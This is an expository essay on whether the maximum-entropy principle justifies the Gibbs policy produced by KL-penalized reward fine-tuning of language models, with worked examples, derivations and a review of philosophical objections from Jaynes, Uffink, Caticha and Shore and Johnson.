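# Is maximum entropy under a reward constraint a justified target for aligned policies?

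## Maximum entropy, Gibbs policies and how fine-tuning leads to them

The principle of maximum entropy (MaxEnt) is the rule of choosing, from all the probability distributions that agree with the known facts, the one that spreads probability most widely. The physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed it in 1957 as a general method of inference and showed that the standard formulas of statistical mechanics, the physics of systems with very many particles, follow from it. When the known fact is the average of some quantity f, each outcome x gets a probability proportional to exp(λf(x)), where λ is a number that depends on that average.

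Fine-tuning language models also leads to this formula. Developers commonly take a model that already writes fluent text, reward it for the outputs they want, and penalize it for diverging from the original model. At the exact optimum, each output's probability is its original probability multiplied by an exponential of its reward, then rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to one. This is called a Gibbs policy, after Josiah Willard Gibbs, who published the physical version in 1902.

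Given this match, the arguments that Jaynes and later writers gave for MaxEnt, and the problems critics found in it, may also apply to the trained model. If the arguments apply, developers have a principled reason to want exactly this distribution of behaviour, including how random it is, whereas if only the problems apply, the distribution is a by-product of a convenient penalty.

### Policies, entropy and KL divergence

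A policy, written π, is a probability distribution over outputs given a prompt or situation. A language model is a policy because it gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and multiplying these along a string gives the probability of the whole string. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), an early source for the method described below, treats language models this way, fixing the prompt x and sampling the continuation y from π(y|x). Most of what follows concerns a single prompt, so the formulas shorten π(y|x) to π(y).

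Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

H(π) = −Σ π(y) log π(y)

Entropy is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. A policy that always gives the same output has zero entropy. A policy that divides its probability equally among N outputs has entropy log N, the maximum for N outputs, so a fair coin has 0.693 nats and a fair die has 1.792. Entropy depends only on the probabilities, so a model that splits its probability equally between two excellent answers has the same entropy as one that splits it equally between two terrible answers.

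The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares a distribution with a reference:

KL(π‖π0) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π0(y))

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise (Gibbs' inequality). It is not symmetric. A policy that always outputs heads has a divergence of 0.693 nats from a fair coin, while the fair coin has an infinite divergence from that policy, because the coin sometimes lands tails and the policy never outputs it. This asymmetry matters for training because a penalty on KL(π‖π0) is infinite if the new policy ever produces an output that the reference rules out, but dropping outputs that the reference produces often adds only a finite penalty.

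### Jaynes's rule and the loaded die

Jaynes's 1957 paper, *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics*, describes the maximum-entropy distribution as "maximally noncommittal with regard to missing information". On this view, any narrower distribution would assume something that the facts do not support.

Jaynes's own toy case comes from lectures at Brandeis in 1962, and van Enk (2014), in *The Brandeis Dice Problem & Statistical Mechanics*, restates it. Someone throws a die a very large number of times and reports that the average was 4.5 spots, where an honest die would give 3.5. What probability should each face have on the next throw? There are six unknowns and only two equations, since the probabilities must sum to one and must average 4.5. A die that shows only fours and fives, equally often, satisfies both. So does one that shows only threes and sixes. Each of these excludes four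 faces, and nothing in the report gives a reason to exclude any. The MaxEnt answer keeps all six:

| Face | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.054 | 0.079 | 0.114 | 0.165 | 0.240 | 0.347 |

Its entropy is 1.614 nats, against 0.693 for the die with only fours and fives. (Critics dispute whether an observed average should act as a constraint on belief in the first place.)

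The numbers come from a short calculation. The task is to maximize −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ subject to Σ pᵢ = 1 and Σ pᵢfᵢ = F, where for the die fᵢ is the number of spots and F is 4.5. Lagrange's method attaches a multiplier to each constraint and looks for a stationary point of the combined expression:

−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ + λ(Σ pᵢfᵢ − F) + μ(Σ pᵢ − 1)

Setting the derivative with respect to pᵢ to zero gives −log pᵢ − 1 + λfᵢ + μ = 0, so log pᵢ is a constant plus λfᵢ. The requirement that the probabilities sum to one fixes the constant, and the result is

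pᵢ = exp(λfᵢ)/Z, with Z = Σ exp(λfᵢ)

The normalizing sum Z is called the partition function, a name from physics. The other constraint fixes λ through the equation F = d log Z/dλ. For the die, λ is about 0.371, which makes each face about 1.45 times as probable as the face with one spot fewer. If the average had been 3.5, λ would have been zero and the distribution would have been uniform.

The exponential solution, p*, is the maximum and not only a stationary point. Because log p* is a constant plus λf, its average is the same under every distribution that satisfies the constraint. So H(p*) − H(p) = KL(p‖p*) for every such p, and by Gibbs' inequality this is positive unless p = p*. The die with only fours and fives has about 0.92 nats less entropy than Jaynes's solution, and this difference equals its KL divergence from that solution.

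All this treats the six faces alike before the average comes in. Suppose there is already a reason to start from some unequal distribution q. The natural generalization is to minimize Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ), the KL divergence from q, under the same constraints. The calculation goes through with log(pᵢ/qᵢ) in place of log pᵢ, and gives

pᵢ = qᵢ exp(λfᵢ)/Z, with Z = Σ qᵢ exp(λfᵢ)

This is the rule of minimum relative entropy. If q is uniform, the factor qᵢ cancels and the rule reduces to MaxEnt. *Prior Probabilities* (Jaynes, 1968) gives the general solution for MaxEnt, in which each known average is a constraint that adds one multiplier and one term to the exponent.

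### Reward fine-tuning and its optimum

A language model first learns to predict text, and developers then usually train it on examples of good responses. In the next stage, the model generates its own responses, each response gets a numerical reward r, and reinforcement learning adjusts the model to raise the expected reward. The reward can come from a reward model, a second network trained to predict human judgments. Ziegler and colleagues asked people to choose the best of four continuations of a text and fitted the reward model to their choices. The reward can also come from a verifier, a program that checks a mathematical answer or runs code. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, calls such rewards "verifiable (non-learned)".

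Maximizing a learned reward alone tends to go badly, because the policy may exploit the reward model's errors. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives this as the reason for the usual remedy, a penalty on distance from a reference policy π0. The objective becomes

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β KL(π‖π0)

where the expectation is over outputs drawn from π. The reference is often the model as it stood before reward training, a choice with consequences of its own. The weight β is the temperature: a small β lets the reward dominate, and a large one holds the policy near the reference. In practice developers spread the penalty over the tokens. Each token incurs a charge of β times the difference between its log-probability under the new model and under the reference, while the reward model's score usually arrives once, at the end.

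The optimum of J takes only a few lines to find. Define the candidate

π*(y) = π0(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z, with Z = Σ π0(y) exp(r(y)/β)

Taking logarithms and rearranging expresses the reward through the candidate: r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π0(y)) + β log Z. Now put this in place of r in the objective:

J(π) = Σ π(y) [β log(π*(y)/π0(y)) + β log Z − β log(π(y)/π0(y))]

The π0 terms cancel, which leaves

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*)

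The term β log Z does not depend on π, and KL(π‖π*) is zero when π equals π* and positive for every other policy. So π* is the unique optimum, and the objective value of any other policy π is lower by exactly β KL(π‖π*).

Ziegler and colleagues stated this optimum in 2019. Most people now cite the proof in an appendix to *Direct Preference Optimization* by Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), who used the formula to train models on human comparisons without a separate reward model. The derivation is still standard. *FestDPO* (2026), for example, repeats it and calls the result the "reward-tilted distribution".

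Under this formula, only differences in reward between outputs for the same prompt affect the policy, since adding a constant to all their rewards multiplies the numerator and Z by the same factor, which cancels. An output with zero probability under the reference keeps zero probability, whatever its reward.

The optimum π* also solves a problem of Jaynes's type, which is to find the policy closest to π0 in KL divergence among those with at least a given expected reward. This is minimum relative entropy with a reward constraint, and its solution is the Gibbs policy π0(y) exp(λr(y))/Z with λ = 1/β. The penalized and constrained problems share their solutions because a policy with at least as much expected reward as π* and a smaller divergence from π0 would score higher on J, which π* already maximizes. Choosing β therefore implicitly sets a reward level. Developers can instead fix the divergence.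 In some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β during training to reach a chosen divergence, 6 nats for one writing task and 10 for another.

With many prompts, a single β yields a constraint on the average over prompts. Nothing forces each prompt to reach the same expected reward.

Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, use an explicit expectation constraint. They maximize the usual penalized reward while requiring the average of a second score g, for safety, to meet a given threshold. If some policy's average safety score exceeds the threshold, the optimum is the Gibbs policy for the reward, multiplied by exp(λg/β) and rescaled, where λ is the multiplier for the safety requirement. Since exp(u + v) = exp(u)exp(v), a developer can train for reward and safety in either order and aim at the same policy. Wachi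 and colleagues also point out that the exponential form comes from the KL term. The derivation assumes nothing about the structure of the reward and needs no model of how people form preferences.

The proof optimizes over every possible distribution, but training a neural network may stop well short of the optimum. Ziegler and colleagues tested this using a known reward, a classifier's score for positive sentiment. They estimated the optimal policy's reward by sampling many continuations from the original model and reweighting them by exp(r/β). After training on two million continuations, their policy's reward was still significantly below the optimum, though further training largely closed the gap. They could not run the comparison at large divergences because the reweighting would have needed too many samples.

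### The entropy bonus as a special case

Reinforcement learning has an older device for keeping a policy varied, which is to add an entropy bonus βH(π) to the expected reward. This is the KL penalty with a uniform reference. If u gives each of N outputs probability 1/N, then KL(π‖u) = log N − H(π), so

E[r] + βH(π) = E[r] − β KL(π‖u) + β log N

and the last term is a constant. The optimum is proportional to exp(r/β), which is Jaynes's formula with reward in the place of spots.

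For any other reference the penalty does more. Expanding the logarithm gives

−KL(π‖π0) = H(π) + Σ π(y) log π0(y)

and the added sum favours outputs that the reference already finds likely. Ziegler and colleagues write that their penalty "plays the role of an entropy bonus", and then list other jobs for it, including keeping the text coherent and on topic while the human judges looked only at style. An entropy bonus alone could not do that job. Their model had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and wrote continuations of 24 tokens, which makes roughly 10¹¹³ possible strings, nearly all of them gibberish. With a uniform reference, the reward would have to supply every bit of grammar and sense by itself.

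### A three-outcome example

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C. The reference policy gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and β = 1.

| Answer | π0 | Reward | π0 · exp(r/β) | Gibbs policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.179 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.292 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1.478 | 0.529 |

The weights sum to Z = 2.793, so log Z is 1.027. Dividing each weight by Z gives the last column. The expected reward rises from 0.70 under the reference to 1.35, and the KL divergence from the reference is 0.323 nats. The objective is therefore 1.35 − 0.323 = 1.027, which equals β log Z, as expected from the proof. A policy that always answers C gets the full reward of 2, but its KL divergence from the reference is log 5, or 1.609 nats, so its objective is only 0.391. The reference policy's own objective is 0.70.

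In the constrained form of the problem, 0.323 nats is the smallest departure from the reference that achieves an expected reward of 1.35. A required reward of 0.70 or less would need no departure, since the reference already meets it. With a required reward of 2, the policy could only give answer C.

With the same rewards, changing β or the reference policy changes the probabilities considerably. Halving β to 0.5 gives C a probability of 0.80, and raising it to 5 gives C only 0.26. With β at 1 and a uniform reference, the probabilities are 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665.

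### Belief and action

Jaynes offered MaxEnt as a rule for what to believe and treated the question of what to do separately. The probability 0.347 for a six describes the state of knowledge of someone who has heard only the average. In the 1968 paper, making a decision also requires a loss function, which specifies how bad each choice would be in each possible state of the world. Entropy helps to supply only the prior probabilities. In *Probability Theory*, Jaynes (1996) describes the subject as "the optimal processing of incomplete information" and covers the entropy principle and decision theory in separate chapters.

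The die example shows that the best action can be deterministic even when beliefs are widely spread. Suppose a bettor holds exactly Jaynes's probabilities and wins a dollar for guessing the next face. Guessing six every time wins with probability 0.347, while drawing each guess at random from Jaynes's probabilities wins with probability 0.228. The bettor does better by always guessing six, and nothing in MaxEnt requires randomizing.

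A policy determines what a system does. In the three-answer example, 0.529 is how often the model gives answer C. It is not a measure of doubt about whether C is best, since the rewards are stipulated. Jaynes's original argument for spreading probability is that a narrower distribution assumes more than the facts support. This does not obviously apply to a policy, because always answering C would not imply knowledge the model lacks. The spread in the formula comes from the penalty, which needs a separate justification. For instance, the reward might be mistaken, or the reference might carry information that the reward leaves out. These reasons concern how to act well with an imperfect objective, while Jaynes's concern belief, and the shared formula alone does not make his reasons apply to policies.

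The two constraints also differ in kind. The die's average of 4.5 is a factual claim that may be true or false, whereas the expected reward of 1.35 is a level that somebody chose, if only by choosing β.

*Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) argues that fine-tuning with a KL penalty amounts to Bayesian inference, with the reference policy as the prior. On this reading the policy is a belief, so Jaynes's arguments could apply to it, provided the exponential of the reward can count as evidence.

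## What a reward constraint says and who sets it

MaxEnt needs a constraint to start from. In the die example, the constraint comes from a record of past throws, which averaged 4.5 spots. That average is a fact about the record, whereas Σ pᵢfᵢ = 4.5 is a condition on a probability distribution for the next throw. The fact does not logically imply the condition, since even a fair die could, very improbably, average 4.5 over a thousand throws. Getting the condition from the data requires a constraint rule, and the usual rule sets the expectation equal to the observed average.

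### Jaynes's argument and Uffink's objection

In his 1968 paper on priors, Jaynes calls information "testable" if there is a procedure for deciding whether any proposed distribution agrees with it. He counts the average of earlier measurements as testable, and so writes it directly as an expectation.

A counting argument then links the result to frequencies. Imagine M repetitions of the experiment, list every possible sequence of results, and keep only the sequences with the stated average. The number of sequences in which the outcomes have frequencies f₁, …, fₙ is

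W = M!/((Mf₁)! … (Mfₙ)!)

and for large M, (log W)/M approaches the entropy of those frequencies. The frequencies that arise in the most ways are therefore the MaxEnt probabilities, and the margin is enormous. With 100 throws averaging 4.5, frequencies close to Jaynes's solution arise in more than 10³⁰ times as many ways as an even split between fours and fives.

Uffink (1996), in *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle*, examined an argument of Jaynes's for the usual rule and judged it unsatisfactory. Uffink argued that people who apply MaxEnt have empirical data, which they can turn into constraints in several ways that lead to "very different probability assignments". According to van Enk, neither Uffink nor Skyrms saw any particular reason to read the die record as a constraint on the next throw. Jaynes's own solution begins with the condition "if we interpret the data as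 imposing the mean value constraint".

The counting argument does not supply the missing reason. Jaynes discards every sequence that lacks the stated average because it would make the given information false. But that information is about earlier throws, and assuming that new throws will have the same average amounts to assuming the constraint rule. If we instead treat all sequences of old and new throws as equally probable, the average of the old throws has no bearing on the next one, and each face keeps a probability of 1/6.

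In *On the relation between plausibility logic and the maximum-entropy principle*, Porta Mana (2009) recommends Uffink's analysis and makes the same distinction between old and new throws. Porta Mana notes that the most rigorous proofs of MaxEnt cover throws that contributed to the average, not new ones. Porta Mana also compared MaxEnt with explicit probability models on fifteen dice problems. The usual MaxEnt rule did badly when the average came from few throws, because its formula does not include the number of throws. After a single throw that lands on six, MaxEnt makes six certain on the next throw. If the average of a single throw is 5, that throw must have been a five, yet MaxEnt makes six nearly twice as probable as five (0.48 against 0.25). With a very large number of throws, Porta Mana found the MaxEnt answers reasonable, but only some of the models reproduced them.

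### A different constraint rule

Caticha (2012), in *Entropic Inference*, defends MaxEnt but rejects the habit of replacing expectations with sample averages. Caticha's alternative requires prior knowledge that the expectation of f is the relevant quantity, and treats its value as unknown. MaxEnt then gives a family of distributions, qᵢ exp(λfᵢ)/Z, with λ left free, and Bayes' theorem estimates λ from n independent observations. The most probable λ satisfies

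⟨f⟩ = f̄ + (1/n) · d log p(λ)/dλ

where ⟨f⟩ is the expectation, f̄ is the sample average and p(λ) is the prior for λ. The correction vanishes as n grows, which brings back the usual rule for large samples.

The two rules differ a lot for small samples. With a normal prior for λ with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the expectation after one throw that lands on six is 5.2 instead of 6, and the probability of another six is 0.55 instead of 1. After ten throws averaging 4.5, the expectation is 4.46 instead of 4.5, so the two rules nearly agree.

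In *Generalized Maximum Entropy*, Cheeseman and Stutz also object to treating an estimated average as exact, and they carry the estimate's uncertainty through the calculation. *Bayesian Inference and the Principle of Maximum Entropy* (2024) puts observations in the likelihood and uses only known expectations as constraints.

Even with a large sample, Bayesian updating and MaxEnt can give different probabilities. Van Enk started from a flat prior over the possible biases of the die and updated on a long-run average of 4.5. This gave a five a probability of 0.262, compared with Jaynes's 0.240, although both distributions have a mean of 4.5. With an average of 3.5, Jaynes's answer is uniform, while van Enk's gives 0.193 each to three and four and 0.141 each to one and six. Whether MaxEnt therefore conflicts with Bayesian conditioning is a separate dispute. Van Enk considers it somewhat futile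 to argue over gaps of this size, because the standard deviations of these probabilities are of the same order of magnitude as the probabilities themselves. The standard deviations do not affect the right odds for a single bet on the next throw, but they do affect the right odds for a bet on two throws.

Anyone who has the individual throws can compute their average square and average cube as well as their average, and Caticha sees nothing in the data alone that favours one function over another. Dimitrov (2012), in *The Art of Probability Assignment*, adds that using only the average of ten measurements breaks MaxEnt's instruction to use all the available information, because the measurements also have a variance.

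### Where the required reward comes from

The condition "expected reward = c" is already a statement about a probability distribution. Anyone who has the policy and the reward function can check it by sampling, so it is testable in Jaynes's sense without any constraint rule. Uffink's objection therefore does not apply to c, but only because c does not summarize any data.

Jaynes did not insist that constraints be well founded. Dimitrov quotes him as allowing that a constraint might be "only the guess of an idiot". Even a baseless guess about a die can turn out wrong, though, because it is about the die, and it is hard to say what would make an expected reward of 1.35 wrong.

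Caticha sorts constraints by whether one knows that a quantity f is relevant and whether one knows its expected value. In physics, one usually knows which quantity is relevant but not its expected value. For the energy of a gas, a thermometer can supply the missing number. In fine-tuning, developers also take the reward to be relevant and start without an expected value for it. But no measurement could supply the correct value, because there is no correct value until somebody chooses a policy.

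The Gibbs policy solves both the constrained and the penalized problem, with the constraint's multiplier λ equal to 1/β, so every required reward between the reference policy's own reward and the highest available reward corresponds to one β. A lower requirement leaves the reference unchanged (λ = 0), and β shrinks to zero as the requirement approaches the maximum. Maximizing reward within a fixed KL budget traces out the same family of policies. For the three-answer example, with rewards 0, 1 and 2, some members of the family are:

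| β | Expected reward | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.013 |
| 1 | 1.35 | 0.323 |
| 0.5 | 1.76 | 0.915 |
| 0.25 | 1.97 | 1.468 |

Choosing a value in one column determines the values in the other two. In practice, developers choose β or a KL budget, and c follows from that choice.

The developer sets β, which is the amount of expected reward they require for each further nat of KL divergence from the reference. Along this family, the smallest achievable divergence rises with the required reward at the rate λ. Near β = 1, raising the expected reward by 0.01 requires about 0.01 nats more divergence, and near β = 0.5 it requires about 0.02.

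A single β constrains only the average reward across prompts, so it can change the policy far more on some prompts than on others. Suppose half the prompts have the rewards above, and the other half have the same reference probabilities but rewards of 0, 0.1 and 0.2. At β = 1 the expected rewards are 1.35 and 0.076, and the constraint fixes only their average, 0.713. On the second half the policy hardly moves, since the reference already scored 0.07 there. It would need a separate β of 0.1 to move as far as it does on the first half. The small change is sensible if small gaps in reward mean that the choice of answer matters little. But if the reward model compresses its scores on, say, legal questions, those questions get less training pressure for no good reason.

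### What the reward's numbers have to mean

The target depends on some features of the reward and not on others. Here is the three-answer example again with β = 1 throughout:

| Rewards for A, B, C | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 |
| 100, 101, 102 | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 |
| 0, 2, 4 | 0.037 | 0.163 | 0.801 |
| 0, 1, 4 | 0.041 | 0.067 | 0.892 |

Adding 100 to every reward raises the expected reward to 101.35 but doesn't change the policy. The same is true of adding a different constant for each prompt. The level c therefore means little until someone fixes the zero of the reward. Multiplying the reward by k has the same effect as dividing β by k, so the third row, where the rewards are doubled, matches the earlier result for β = 0.5. If a lab reports training with "β = 0.1", that is uninformative unless it also gives the scale of the reward.

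The last row keeps the order of the answers and stretches one gap, and C's probability rises from 0.53 to 0.89. No adjustment of β can undo this, because β stretches all gaps equally. A policy that simply picked the highest reward would answer C under every row of the table and would need only the ranking. The Gibbs policy needs to know how much better C is than B, relative to how much better B is than A. (A pass-or-fail reward avoids the difficulty. It has only one gap, whose size β can absorb.)

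For reward models that developers fit to human comparisons, the gaps usually come from the Bradley–Terry model, named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It assumes that a judge prefers output y₁ to output y₂ with probability

P(y₁ ≻ y₂) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r(y₁) − r(y₂))))

so the difference in reward equals the log-odds of preference, log(P/(1 − P)). A gap of 1 means that 73% of judgments favour the better output, and a gap of 3 means 95%. Comparisons within a prompt identify these differences and leave the constant free, which is harmless because the constant cancels. Putting the log-odds into the Gibbs formula gives

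π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = π0(y₁)/π0(y₂) × (P(y₁ ≻ y₂)/P(y₂ ≻ y₁))^(1/β)

At β = 1, the policy's odds between two answers are the reference's odds multiplied by the judges' odds.

This gives the reward some of the factual content that c lacks. Rewards of 0, 1, 4 now predict that 95% of judgments will favour C over B, while rewards of 0, 1, 2 predict 73%. But the gap between two rewards measures how much people agree on which answer is better, which can differ from how much the choice matters. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without a typo to the same answer with one, so that gap is large. A panel of non-experts may split evenly between two medical answers, one of them dangerous, which makes the gap zero.

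The Bradley–Terry model can also be false. Suppose the judges fall into three equal camps, which rank the answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two thirds of the judges then prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. No assignment of rewards reproduces these preferences. If developers collect all three comparisons equally often, the best fit gives all the answers the same reward, and the Gibbs policy equals the reference policy. If they collect only A against B and B against C, the model fits the data perfectly, puts A's reward 1.39 above C's, and implies that 80% of judges prefer A to C, when only a third do. The target policy therefore depends on which pairs the developers chose to show the judges.

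Even without cycles, the numbers inferred from choices depend on the assumed curve. Thurstone's older model uses the normal distribution where Bradley and Terry use the logistic. With preference rates of 73% for B over A and 95% for C over B, Bradley–Terry gives gaps of 1 and 3, and Thurstone's model gives about 0.62 and 1.67. The ratio between the gaps differs, so the two models lead to different targets at every β. Uffink's objection does apply to fine-tuning here. As Wachi and colleagues pointed out, the Gibbs form needs no model of human preferences, but the reward inside it does, and that model has the same role as the constraint rule for the die.

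### A requirement instead of evidence

A defender of the Gibbs policy can treat the reward constraint as a requirement instead of as evidence, like an engineer's specification that a bridge must carry forty tonnes. On this view, "expected reward of at least c" is the specification, the reference policy is the existing design, and minimizing relative entropy means changing the design only as much as needed to meet the specification. Caticha describes the rule for beliefs in nearly these terms, as changing them only as far as new information requires, and the defender applies the same rule with a requirement in place of information.

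This seems to me the best available reply.

It explains why the policy stays random without treating that randomness as doubt. The reference policy was varied, and removing more of its variety than the requirement demands would be a change nobody requested. It also fits some real practice. In Wachi and colleagues' method, someone sets a threshold for the average safety score, and that determines the multiplier.

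The fit is looser for ordinary reward training. A specification comes before the design, but developers usually set β and find out the reward level c afterwards. A learned reward has no fixed zero, so nobody can say in advance why 1.35 is adequate and 1.25 is not, and developers could hardly set c first. Least change explains why the policy should belong to the Gibbs family, but the developer has to judge where in the family it should lie.

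The requirement is also odd for many purposes, because it concerns an average. At an expected reward of 1.35, the policy in the example still gives answer A 18% of the time. That may be fine if A is merely dull, but if A is dangerous, the natural requirement is never to give it. The least change that achieves this is to drop A and rescale the rest, which gives B a probability of 0.6 and C 0.4. The resulting policy has an expected reward of 1.40 and a divergence of 0.693 nats. Both this policy and the Gibbs policy are least-change solutions, but to different requirements, so the defender has to say why the requirement should be on the average.

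Least change is only a virtue if the reference is worth preserving, and it also presupposes a way to measure change. KL(π‖π0) is one of many. Another is the same divergence with its arguments reversed, and another is total variation, the amount of probability that has to move from some answers to others. Each of them picks out a different policy with an expected reward of exactly 1.35:

| Measure of change | A | B | C |
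|---|---|---|---|
| KL(π‖π0) | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 |
| KL(π0‖π) | 0.214 | 0.223 | 0.564 |
| Total variation | 0.175 | 0.300 | 0.525 |

The differences are modest here but can be drastic in other cases. If the required reward is the maximum of 2, the policy must always answer C. KL(π‖π0) is then 1.609 nats, but KL(π0‖π) is infinite because the new policy never gives some answers that the reference sometimes gives. A defender of the Gibbs policy therefore needs a reason to measure change by KL(π‖π0) in particular.

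## Axioms that single out entropy

Minimizing relative entropy is one of many rules for moving from a prior distribution q to a distribution p that satisfies some constraints. Shore and Johnson (1978), in *Axiomatic Derivation of the Principle of Maximum Entropy*, argued that it is the only consistent rule. If their argument also applies to policies, it provides the missing reason to measure change by KL(π‖π0).

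The report, which became a journal article in 1980, departed from the usual defence of MaxEnt. Earlier writers had proved that entropy is the only measure of uncertainty with certain properties, and then recommended maximizing it. That proof leaves open why anyone should maximize the measure. Shore and Johnson instead placed conditions on the inference rule itself. They assumed that the rule minimizes some function of p and q, and looked for the functions that make it meet the conditions.

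### The four axioms

Write q∘I for the distribution that the rule produces from the prior q and the information I.

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Uniqueness | The rule gives one answer | q∘I is a single distribution |
| Invariance | A change of coordinates makes no difference | Γ(q∘I) = (Γq)∘(ΓI) |
| System independence | Separate information about separate systems gives the same result whether one treats them separately or jointly | (q₁q₂)∘(I₁ ∧ I₂) = (q₁∘I₁)(q₂∘I₂) |
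| Subset independence | One can update the probabilities within a subset of outcomes on their own or as part of the whole | [q∘(I ∧ M)] given S = (q given S)∘I_S |

Γ is the change of coordinates. In the last row, the outcomes are divided into separate subsets, S is one of them, I_S is the part of I that concerns probabilities within S, and M is information about the total probability of each subset. For example, learning something about the even faces of a die should not change the relative probabilities of one, three and five. Shore and Johnson trace all four axioms to the single principle that two ways of solving the same problem should give the same result.

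The proof first uses subset independence, which implies that the probabilities outside S cannot affect whether moving a little probability from one outcome in S to another improves the function's value. The function must therefore be a sum with one term per outcome, Σ F(pᵢ, qᵢ). Invariance then restricts F, because stretching the coordinates near a point lowers the densities p and q there by the same factor. Only their ratio can matter, so the sum becomes Σ qᵢΦ(pᵢ/qᵢ) for some function Φ.

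System independence determines Φ. With a constraint on the average of f, Lagrange's method gives

Φ′(pᵢ/qᵢ) = λfᵢ + constant

Now take two systems, and let u and v be the ratios of new to old probability for an outcome of each. In the joint problem, Φ′ has to equal a term from the first system plus a term from the second. If the joint result is the product of the separate results, its ratio is uv, so

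Φ′(uv) = a(u) + b(v)

for some functions a and b. Among continuous functions, only logarithms turn products into sums in this way. So Φ(y) is y log y, up to terms that do not affect the answer, and the sum is Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ), the KL divergence.

The second stage has a gap when the outcomes form a finite list, because they can be relabeled but have no coordinates to stretch. Johnson and Shore (1983), in *Comments on and correction to "Axiomatic derivation of the principle of maximum entropy"*, acknowledged that their axioms do not yield the rule in the discrete case. They repaired the proof by adding an axiom that the prior stays unchanged if the new information is consistent with it. Applying the result to language models requires this corrected version, because strings of tokens are discrete.

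### Uffink's objection

In *Can the maximum entropy principle be explained as a consistency requirement?* (1995), Uffink argued that the uniqueness proofs are flawed or rest on "unreasonably strong assumptions". The most important assumption is the product in the third axiom. In *Maximum Entropy Principle in statistical inference* (2018), Jizba and Korbel explain that the axiom's wording requires only that separate and joint treatment of two systems agree, but its formula also requires the systems to be statistically independent after the update. This is a stronger requirement, because lacking information about a connection between the systems is different from having information that there is none.

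With the weaker axiom, a whole family of rules survives. According to the theorem that Jizba and Korbel attribute to Uffink, a rule that starts from a uniform prior may maximize

U(p) = (Σ pᵢ^α)^(1/(1−α))

for any α above zero. The logarithm of U is the Rényi entropy, and another increasing function of U is the Tsallis entropy, which some physicists use for strongly correlated systems. For a given α both select the same distribution, since they have the same maximum. As α approaches 1, the Rényi entropy becomes the ordinary entropy, and the rule becomes MaxEnt.

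At α = 2, maximizing U means minimizing Σ pᵢ². For the die that averaged 4.5, the resulting probabilities rise linearly from 0.024 for a one to 0.310 for a six, whereas Jaynes's rise exponentially from 0.054 to 0.347.

The disputed product arises when there are two systems. Suppose someone knows only that a coin in Paris lands heads with probability 0.75 and that a coin in Tokyo does too.

| Rule | Both heads | Only Paris heads | Only Tokyo heads | Both tails |
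|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxEnt | 0.5625 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0.0625 |
| α = 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

Both rules give each coin a 0.75 probability of heads, so neither contradicts what the person knows. But under the second rule, a tail in Paris guarantees a head in Tokyo.

*Updating Probabilities* (Caticha and Giffin, 2006) makes the weaker axiom precise by applying it when the systems are already known to be independent, so that the search covers only product distributions. Every member of the family then passes, because the sum for a product, Σ (uᵢvⱼ)^α, equals Σ uᵢ^α times Σ vⱼ^α, and each factor can be optimized alone. Without that restriction, members of the family can fail the axiom, because treating the systems jointly can also change the answer for a single system. For two dice that each average 4.5, for example, the α = 2 rule gives each die different probabilities when the dice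 are treated jointly than when each is treated alone.

A theorem of Jeff Paris and Alena Vencovská derives MaxEnt without assuming that the rule minimizes or maximizes anything. *Maximum Entropy and Inductive Logic II* (Landes 2015) presents it as a theorem about any procedure that takes a body of knowledge and returns one probability distribution. The result must not depend on names or on irrelevant knowledge, and it must not change when one learns something one already believes. A fourth condition resembles subset independence, and a fifth requires small changes in knowledge to have small effects. The sixth, independence, says that if one knows only the probability of v₃ and the probabilities of v₁ and v₂ given v₃, then v₁ and v₂ must be independent given v₃. This condition directly prescribes the MaxEnt answer for the two coins. The theorem removes one of Shore and Johnson's assumptions,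 but anyone who rejects their product formula will reject the independence condition for the same reason.

### Defences of the logarithm

Caticha and Giffin accept the weaker axiom and try to recover the usual entropy from it. They first show that the axiom leaves a one-parameter family of entropies, here labelled by α. They then argue that α must be the same for all systems. If a system on Earth has one value and an independent system in a distant galaxy has another, someone who reasons about both together must still use a single value. This joint inference agrees with the separate ones only if all three values are equal. Any other system independent of the distant one must share that value too. They fix the value from experience, since statistical mechanics uses α = 1 and succeeds for physical systems in or near thermal equilibrium.

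The argument for a universal α assumes that one rule should cover every system. Even if we grant that, the final step relies on empirical evidence from thermodynamics. That evidence is impressive, but an argument that needs it does not show that consistency alone selects entropy.

In *Entropy, Information, and the Updating of Probabilities* (2021), Caticha instead describes entropy as a tool that people design for updating probabilities. Under the principle of least change, two systems that are independent in the prior stay independent if the new information contains nothing about a connection between them. Caticha writes that this criterion "is not a consistency requirement". It is a default, and the systems may turn out to be correlated.

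This concedes Uffink's main point but gives a better reason for the product. *Nonadditive Entropies Yield Probability Distributions with Biases not Warranted by the Data* (Pressé, Ghosh and colleagues, 2013) makes a similar case against the rival entropies. The two coins illustrate it, because someone who knows only each coin's bias has no grounds to rule out two tails.

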